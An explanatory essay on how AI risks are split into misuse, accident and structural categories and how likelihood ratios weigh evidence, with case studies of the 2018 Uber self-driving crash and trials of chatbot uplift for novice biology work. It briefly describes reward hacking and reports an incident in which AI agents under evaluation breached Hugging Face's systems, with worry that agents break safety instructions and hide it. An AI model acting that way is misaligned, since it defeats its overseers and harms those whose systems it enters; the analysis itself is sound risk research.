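# Misuse, accident and structural risk from AI, and what counts as evidence for each

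## The three categories, and what makes an observation evidence

Researchers, companies and governments commonly sort AI risks into misuse, where people intend harm; accident, where systems fail; and structural risk, which comes from the conditions under which many parties build and use the technology. Someone who regards a danger as misuse will probably study criminals and propose limits on access, while someone who regards the same danger as an accident is more likely to study the software and propose better training or testing. It is harder to say whether the category should also determine which facts bear on the size of the danger. That depends on what the categories mean and on what makes any fact evidence.

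### What the categories cover

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Telephone fraud is an everyday example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in which scammers cloned the voice of an executive or a family member and tricked the victim into transferring money. In one study it cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. The software in such cases works as its user intended, by producing the requested voice.

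In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetent use. They concede that "misuse" is a political word because people disagree about what is harmful, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. An intervention is any step meant to reduce a risk, from a change in training to a law or treaty. The interventions they describe apply at successive stages of misuse. A developer can restrict who gets a capability, a platform can limit the damage once someone has used it, and a court can punish the culprit afterwards.

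Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because breaking it does not lower the reward. A penalty for broken vases would fix that one case, but the designers would still have to foresee every other fragile thing in the building.

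The same robot, if rewarded for finding no mess in the office, might disable its own vision. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Many people would now call it misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend, and would distinguish it from ordinary mistakes, but in 2016 the word "accident" covered both.

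Structural risk is the risk of harm that arises from incentives, competition or institutions and would remain even if any one party behaved better. For example, AI makes personal data cheaper to collect and easier to turn into money, so a shop that refuses to track its customers may lose ground to rivals that do, and the rivals will track those customers anyway. This can happen even if every system works as designed and no shopkeeper means any harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, list privacy erosion among harms of this kind. Under a one-agent test based on their discussion, a risk is structural if changing one person's, firm's or system's behaviour would not have much reduced the harm. The word "much" leaves room for judgement, so people applying the test to the same event can reach different answers.

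Zwetsloot and Dafoe were mostly recommending a structural perspective, which means asking how incentives and institutions contribute to any risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author distinguish this perspective from a category of risk. They use the example of avalanches, where one can try to stop each hiker who might set one off or look at how steep the trails are. If structure is a perspective, they argue, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is structural, because any risk can be looked at that way. One can still ask how much incentives add to a particular risk. The distinction matters for evidence because, if structural risk is a category, finding that a harm was structural tends to count against calling it an accident, whereas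 if it is a perspective, the same harm can be both.

The line between misuse and misalignment is not firm either. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the researcher Richard Ngo argues that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own. What happens next may look the same as if the system had acted without being told to.

### How the split came about

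Accidents became a topic in machine-learning research partly in reaction to public discussion of superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and his five co-authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought such extreme scenarios invited imprecise speculation, so they asked where the design of an ordinary system goes wrong. Designers may specify the wrong objective. They may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Or they may have the right objective but the system still behaves badly, because its training data are poor or because it tries something dangerous while it learns. Their paper sets out five research problems under these three headings, each with proposed experiments. At first, therefore, evidence about accident risk meant the behaviour of a system in a test environment, and an intervention meant a better training method. *Concrete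 Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems with real cases and examined what the technical scheme had failed to address.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers intentional harm, which it distinguishes from the unintended harm studied in AI safety research. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors, including Dario Amodei. It presents scenarios for digital, physical and political security, such as automated phishing, drone attacks and mass surveillance, based on what AI systems could already do and what seemed plausible within five years. Many of its proposals, such as assessing the risks of a piece of research before publishing it, came from computer security and other fields whose findings can be used for good or harm.

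They left out threats from the "dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors", such as competing groups cutting corners on safety, which they called real and urgent but beyond their scope. Allan Dafoe was another of the 26, and a year later he and Remco Zwetsloot called the split between accident and misuse a prevailing approach in the field. They added the structural perspective because they thought the two older perspectives looked only at the last step before the harm.

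The label "accident" has since lost support. In a forum post titled *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when he expected reckless deployment, and that "misuse" suggests a villain when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that it is "structural" that sounds as if no particular person or organisation is at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, could not tell how much of the dispute was about the connotations of a word and how much was about how disaster would happen. His complaint is fair, since observations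 could settle only the second kind of disagreement.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), divides what used to be called accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that harm will follow. OpenAI's vocabulary changed in a similar way. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists "drastic accidents" among the dangers, while the later *How we think about safety and alignment* has "misaligned AI" in the corresponding place. Bengio and colleagues use different names again.

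| Source | A person means harm | The system goes wrong | The wider setting produces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | misuse | accidents | structure |
| OpenAI, earlier list | misuse | drastic accidents | societal disruption |
| OpenAI, later list | human misuse | misaligned AI | societal disruption |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse | misalignment, mistakes | structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | malicious use | malfunctions | systemic risks |

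The columns correspond only roughly. OpenAI's definition of misaligned behaviour covers anything out of line with human values, instructions, goals or intent, including unintended side effects of work done for a user. An agent that does damage through ignorance could therefore be misaligned under OpenAI's definition but only mistaken under Google DeepMind's. Bengio and colleagues use "malfunctions" for both unreliable output, such as made-up facts or faulty code, and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

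The term "systemic" needs the most care. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and they discuss two, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Economy-wide job losses would plainly count as structural by the one-agent test, since one employer's restraint would hardly change the total. Dependence on companion apps, which they discuss under the second heading, is less clear, because the maker of a popular app could reduce some of it alone. They point out that in the European Union's AI Act, "systemic" refers to "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models. A vast cyberattack by criminals could be a systemic risk under the Act and malicious use under Bengio and colleagues' categories, which they describe as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

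AI risks do not have to be sorted by source. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the United Nations' scientific panel on AI arranged its first findings in seven subject areas, including the economy, security and human rights.

### When an observation counts as evidence

Sorting a risk gives no measure of its size. For that one needs observations, and some observations are worth much more than others. The standard way to express their worth is the likelihood ratio: how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 should lower it. At exactly 1 the observation is no evidence either way, however striking it may be. The rule for updating is short when one states beliefs as odds:

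odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives a 50% probability to accident risk being high and 50% to it being low. A year then passes without a serious system failure, which has a probability of 0.2 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one quarter. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 4, so the probability that accident risk is high falls from 50% to 20%.

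A person's final estimate depends on their starting estimate as well as the ratio, so two people can agree on the ratio and still disagree about the danger. Someone who began at 90% would hold odds of 9 to 4 after the same year, or about 69%.

The same year may not change a belief about structural risk. Suppose a year without a serious failure has a probability of 0.6 whether structural risk is high or low, perhaps because the harm in question, such as the slow loss of privacy, involves no failures. The ratio is then 1, and a belief of 50% stays at 50%. A year with a serious failure is also equally probable on both hypotheses, at 0.4, so anyone who treats quiet years as irrelevant to structural risk must treat years with serious failures as irrelevant too. A year with a serious failure is still evidence about accident risk, because its probability is 0.8 if that risk is high and 0.2 if it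 is low. The ratio is 4, and belief that the risk is high rises from 50% to 80%.

The ratio depends on the probabilities put in at the start, and the name of the category does not supply them. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Someone who accepts that judgement, and who worries about accidents from later and stronger systems, should expect a quiet year now almost regardless of how dangerous those later systems will be. The ratio is then close to 1, even though the risk is still classed as an accident. For structural risk, the ratio can move away from 1. If the worry is that competition makes firms skimp on testing, serious failures should be more frequent where competitive pressure is strong, so a quiet year is some evidence that the pressure is weak.

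The way people collect observations also changes the ratio. Bengio and colleagues note that victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep silent out of embarrassment, and that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from databases of reported incidents. A low count of reported scams is therefore fairly probable even if scams are common, so it is weak evidence that they are rare. They also call the evidence base uneven. Harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security have solid empirical support, while the case for some other risks, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

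In September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed a breach in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*). The panel's default interpretation is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It worries more that the way developers now train agents can leave them with aims nobody gave them, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Either explanation makes a breach fairly probable, so the breach alone does little to show how much each contributed. Other observations are needed to determine that, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals.

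The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Uncertainty is not an observation, so it has no likelihood ratio and cannot count as evidence. A thorough search that finds nothing can be evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the danger if it existed.

Waiting until the ratios become overwhelming is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Much of the argument about AI risk is therefore about observations that shift belief somewhat without settling the question, so it matters where people have looked. A laboratory focused on misuse will measure what a malicious user could achieve,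 and may never record the pressure on its engineers to ship. This leaves open whether the category determines what counts as evidence or only where people look for it.

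## A self-driving test car kills a pedestrian, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) named her as Elaine Herzberg, 49. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had installed an experimental driving system in the car, a Volvo. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its final report 20 months after the crash. Before then, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used the crash to argue that talk of accidents and misuse leaves out the pressures behind a harm, and the NTSB's findings can be used to check that argument.

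### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records of what its sensors detected and how its software responded. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, it reclassified her using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its label for unknown objects, then settled briefly on "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people who do that.

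The changes of label mattered because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed. It predicted movement by combining those positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following a traffic lane. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, which were either standing still or moving along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it had no room to steer around her.

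Two braking functions might still have helped, but Uber had restricted its own and switched off the other. When Uber's software recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay the company called action suppression. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although nothing alerted the operator that it had begun. After that second, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

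Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians, whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and because the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

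That left the operator, a 44-year-old woman who had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it, too late to do more than begin to steer. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that showed information about the driving system, but the tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

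### What the NTSB blamed, and whom it asked to act

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to watch a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times, which gave her plenty of opportunity to become complacent.

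The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

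The NTSB named two further factors. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment, and Arizona's transport department had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing. Arizona let companies test without applying for permission if a person was in the car. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

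The investigation ended in six recommendations to four recipients.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked it to do |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety report from everyone who tests on public roads; evaluate the reports continuously |
| State of Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators; have experts review it before granting a permit |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures |
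| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish setting up its safety management system |

Five of the six recommendations went to public authorities or to their association, although the probable cause was one employee's inattention. One reason is that Uber had already put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB also reasoned that Uber was only one of many developers testing on public roads, and that improvements at Uber would not change how the others behaved.

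This counts against the idea that investigators see only the category they start with. The NTSB's report has "Highway Accident Report" on its cover, but it treats an inattentive operator, limited software, a careless company and a passive state government as parts of one explanation. However, this is only one inquiry, by an agency whose job includes recommending changes to regulators. Research on accident investigation manuals gives more reason to worry that investigators find what their methods are designed to find. The NTSB's inquiry also had a gap. The NTSB criticised Uber's decision to use one operator per car, which Uber said allowed it to put more test cars on the road, but the findings do not cover why Uber wanted more cars or whether competition with other developers was a factor.

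### Looking behind the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose article appeared in February 2019, nine months before the final report, were interested in competition. They thought the older perspectives stopped at the last step before a harm, meaning either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. People who stop there tend to propose remedies for that same step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous technology, or punishment for the culprit. If the chain of causes is longer, someone could also intervene earlier.

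In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, commentators at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system, but investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad next to competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that more and better engineers might have helped, but that reducing the risk also meant changing those pressures, for example through regulation and legal liability.

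The final report supports some of this. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018), the official account available when they wrote, put the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and repeated Uber's explanation that emergency braking was off to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". MIT Technology Review pointed out at the time that the preliminary findings did not address whether 1.3 seconds would have been enough. Judging by the later simulation, it probably would have been for Volvo's system, but probably not for Uber's, which limited how quickly braking could build up to an extra 5 metres per second squared in each second. Braking within that limit for the whole 1.2 seconds would have reduced the car's speed by ½ × 5 × 1.2², or 3.6 metres per second (about 8 mph), so the car would still have hit Herzberg at around 35 mph.

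The commentators who blamed the vision system also had a better case than Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed. Uber's software detected an object but did not recognise that a person was walking into the road. Uber's later simulation of the crash suggests that this failure mattered. With software from September 2018, the simulated car classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the crash.

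The biggest omission in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 account is the operator, whose inattention the NTSB later named as the probable cause. They wanted to examine causes further back than the last step, but a reader who knew only their account would not learn that a person whose job was to watch the road had been looking at a phone. Details continued to change as others retold the story. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes the pedestrian who died as a passenger.

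The engineers' reasoning is harder to establish. The NTSB recorded radar interference, conflicting commands and false alarms as technical reasons for the limits on braking. The claim about competitors and the chief executive fits press reports from the time. Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* describes a staff meeting in late 2018 at which employees asked about the outlet's investigation into infighting and missed warning signs at the unit. The investigation was based on half a dozen people who worked there at the time of the crash. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, dismissed the story as sensational. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, denied that it gave a true picture but conceded, "We have screwed up." This is decent evidence that the unit had problems, but it does not show why anyone limited the brakes.

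Both kinds of reason could also have applied at once. A car that brakes sharply for no reason is a technical problem, and it also embarrasses the team in front of a new boss. The engineers were fairly likely to restrict the brakes whether or not they were worried about competitors, so the likelihood ratio described in the previous section is close to 1. Uber's changes after the crash are somewhat better evidence. It changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, and by 20 December 2018 it was testing again with Volvo's braking switched on. Engineers could therefore overcome the obstacles within nine months, and Uber had chosen to test on public roads before they did. A company would do that if it was in a hurry, but also if it failed to see the need to overcome them first.

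### Influence in both directions

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, the pressure on Uber's engineers is an example of structure influencing AI, because existing incentives led people to build or use a system in a riskier way. Their military example is the view of Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and could then act faster than human decision-makers could. Officials in that position may know that the weapons could malfunction and still feel unable to do without them. Within a country, legislatures and courts can change such incentives for everyone at once if regulators have enough money and expertise, but no authority can do this between countries.

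AI can also influence structure, by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of railways before the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, the timetables for moving troops were so tightly connected that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Leaders who thought they were defending themselves had little time to wait, and each mobilisation alarmed other governments. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways contributed to the war, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.

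Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. A country is less likely to launch a nuclear attack if it expects the victim to be able to strike back, and countries protect this ability by hiding missiles in submarines or moving them around on land. If AI made it much easier to locate those missiles from sensor data, a government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might fire first in a crisis, even if it did not want war. The war could happen without AI systems doing any of the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

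The two directions need different evidence. Emails, test schedules and interviews might show that competition led a company to take risks with a car. Judging the nuclear scenario requires knowing how well states can track each other's submarines and how leaders behave when they think their weapons are vulnerable. In that scenario, an investigator who examined the AI software would find nothing wrong with it. For this reason, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers.

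### How much one party can change

The one-agent test comes from a difference in what people imagine changing under each perspective. People who think about misuse imagine a criminal with different motives or less access to the technology, while those who think about accidents imagine a more patient or competent engineer. In both cases, changing one agent would make harm much less likely. In their structural perspective, Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would make hardly any difference. The avalanche comparison, which they also use, illustrates this, since persuading one of a hundred skiers to stay off a dangerous slope does little to prevent an avalanche.

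To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose five companies are developing a dangerous technology and each independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If one company stops, the total risk depends on what its rivals do.

| What happens | Chance of at least one disaster |
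|---|---|
| All five continue | 9.6% |
| One stops and nobody takes over its work | 7.8% |
| One stops and its rivals take over half of its work | 8.7% |
| One stops and its rivals take over all of its work | 9.6% |
| All five continue but halve their own risk | 4.9% |

In the fourth row, the remaining companies each do a quarter more work, which raises their individual risk from 2% to about 2.5% and returns the total to its original level. This is the purest case of structural risk, since one company's restraint doesn't reduce the total. In the second row, its restraint removes about a fifth of the danger, which may or may not count as "much". The test therefore measures how structural a risk is rather than sorting risks into two categories.

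The result also depends on how the danger is distributed. If one reckless company had an 8% chance of causing a disaster and the other four had 0.4% each, the total would again be about 9.5%, but stopping the reckless company would cut it to 1.6%. Someone who knew only the total could not tell whether to look for a bad company or bad incentives. They would need to know each company's share of the risk and whether its rivals would take over its work if it stopped, and calling the risk structural doesn't establish either.

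By this test the crash in Tempe was not structural. The operator could probably have avoided it by watching the road. Uber could probably have prevented it by leaving Volvo's automatic braking on, and might have done so by keeping a second person in the car. It is odd that the leading example of a structural cause fails the test for structural risk, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe were mainly recommending a perspective, and incentives can contribute to a harm that one person could still have prevented.

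Uber's improvements removed only Uber's share of the risk that some test car will kill somebody, because in November 2019 other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had at the time of the crash. Arizona could have reduced the risk further by tightening its rules, but 21 states had no regulations on testing, and a developer who found Arizona too strict could have moved to one of them. Other states would then have taken over the testing, much as rival companies can take over work that one company stops. A federal requirement would be harder to avoid, which is a good argument for the NTSB's two recommendations to NHTSA.

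A national legislature is also a single party, and it can often greatly reduce a risk by changing the law. If it counted as the one agent in the test, very few risks inside a country would be structural. The test therefore makes sense only if the one agent is someone acting under the rules and the people who make the rules count as part of the structure.

### Whether to call it an accident

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but wrote in a separate statement that the event "was not an accident". He argued that accidents are unforeseeable, and that everything about this crash was predictable except the exact time and place. People are poor at monitoring machines that usually work. Nearly three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, and most happen between intersections, away from crosswalks.

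Krueger made the same complaint about AI catastrophe in 2023, most bluntly in the comments under his post: "A known side-effect is not an accident." He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change, and that most people would accept some of that risk for a large personal benefit. On this view, calling such a catastrophe an accident excuses people who knew about the danger.

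Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, President Carter set up a commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", which assigned plenty of blame in its report. Byrnes also wanted to keep some word for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system did not want. He said newcomers tend to assume that the worry is about villains, however often he tells them otherwise.

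Rob Bensinger defended the distinction on similar grounds. If someone tries to become a dictator using an AI system they cannot control, he would class the outcome as an accident, because their intentions make no difference once the system stops doing what they want. Another commenter had suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Bensinger objected that researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor. Rohin Shah, who had brought up Boeing, conceded to Krueger that the word suggests blamelessness when nobody is deploying a product.

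Krueger and Byrnes disagreed less than the post's title suggests. Krueger later added that he objected mainly to presenting accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed that they do not cover everything, and gave the example of a war in which each side's AI system does what its generals want and the crossfire kills everyone. Evidence could support or weaken Krueger's claim about incentives. If developers who know about a serious danger regularly go ahead because they expect their rivals to, he is probably right about where most of the risk comes from.

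*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Clarke and Whittlestone, had tried to avoid such arguments a year earlier. It treats structure first as a perspective, then describes two groups of risks that this perspective brings out, which correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. The first group is AI risks with structural causes. The second is risks, such as nuclear war, that AI may increase without being directly involved. Both groups overlap with misuse and accidents. For example, if pressure to publish research puts a powerful model in the hands of people who use it for mass misinformation, the result is misuse with a structural cause. Clarke and Whittlestone put the Uber crash in the first group and said that it "could also be well-described" as an accident, because the engineers had shown some incompetence.

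A commenter objected to that last point, finding it hard to believe the engineers had not realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed and said "partly" would have been a better word than "well". Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. One could call a case misuse, accident or structural according to which of these it mostly involves, but by then Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" means and found the labels more confusing than useful.

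The same discussion includes a more practical suggestion, a scale borrowed from law. It runs from intent down through oblique intent (knowing that harm would happen as a side effect), recklessness (knowing there was a chance of harm) and negligence (missing a chance of harm that one should have known about) to accident (harm that one could not have been expected to foresee). The steps differ mostly in what people knew, so the scale shows what evidence to collect. There is a fair amount of it about Uber. The company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. According to Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, a manager in the unit had warned executives about safety days before the crash. The NTSB does not assign fault, but it concluded that Uber should have anticipated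 people crossing between intersections, which makes it hard to class the company's part in the crash as an accident.

Some of this evidence existed before the fatal crash. In the preceding 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. That record would have seemed reassuring, but the personnel files were more worrying. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed nine of them. Supervisors usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation, so they probably missed others.

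## The claim that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon

The claim that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon is the standard example of a misuse claim. It mostly concerns attacks that have not happened, so people who worry about it have to infer the danger from tests, experiments and company records, whereas investigators in Tempe had a crash to reconstruct. AI developers set biological thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which dangers they test for.

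### How uplift becomes risk

The debate centres on uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with their chance without it. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try, whether they can get help from a capable model, how likely they would be to succeed without it, and how well defences work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try in a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI and a 3 in 10,000 chance with it. AI then raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chance of at least one success that year from about 10% to about 26%. Changes in the other factors can matter just as much.

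| Situation | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets help from AI | 0.1 |
| Everybody gets help from AI | 0.3 |
| Only half of them can get a model to help | 0.2 |
| Everybody gets help, and twice as many people try | 0.6 |
| Everybody gets help, but defences stop two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded | 0.1 |

In the last row, better defences cancel the uplift. Someone who knows only that AI triples a novice's chances cannot tell which row is closest to the truth.

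Each kind of evidence helps estimate a different factor. Knowledge tests question the model directly, so they show how much useful information it could offer. Trials that compare novices with and without chatbots measure uplift and also show how often novices succeed unaided. Attempts to break safeguards show whether people could get a model to help them. Records of real attackers show who tries, at least among those who get caught. None of this evidence reveals much about defences outside the AI companies.

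Models do well on the knowledge tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks specialised questions about solving laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Anthropic, which runs this test on its own models, cautions that AI's contribution to biological risk depends on more than performance on a "quiz". *BioTIER* (2026) tests access by checking whether models decline direct questions about sensitive biology. Its developers consider uplift trials the most direct check on the threat, but too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models.

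### Trials with and without chatbots

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' usual filters against dangerous requests were off, so the trial measured how much the chatbots helped people who already had unfiltered access.

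Four of the people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

The more detailed results mostly favoured the chatbots. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with a chatbot than without one reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that chatbots helped at all at about 86%.

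So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. They later calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 73% chance of a statistically significant result if chatbots tripled the odds of success, and a 36% chance if chatbots doubled the odds.

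These figures give a rough likelihood ratio. At the usual 5% threshold, a non-significant result has a probability of 0.27 if chatbots triple the odds and about 0.95 if they make no difference. The ratio is about 0.28, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now give tripling a probability of about 22%. For doubling, the ratio is 0.67 and the probability is 40%. The exact counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect, because the group without chatbots did slightly better. The trial should therefore lower anyone's belief that the models of mid-2025 gave a large uplift, but it provides little evidence about whether they gave a modest one.

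The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without chatbots and 27% with them. They also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of that risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

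Parry and colleagues also asked how the forecasters would estimate the outbreak risk if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with chatbots and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, a little more than double, although the success rate was five times higher with chatbots. A total risk can grow less than one of its parts does. For example, if a part that made up a quarter of the risk grows fivefold, the total doubles. The survey counted laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, so its outbreak estimate combines accident with misuse, and much of it may have nothing to do with novices.

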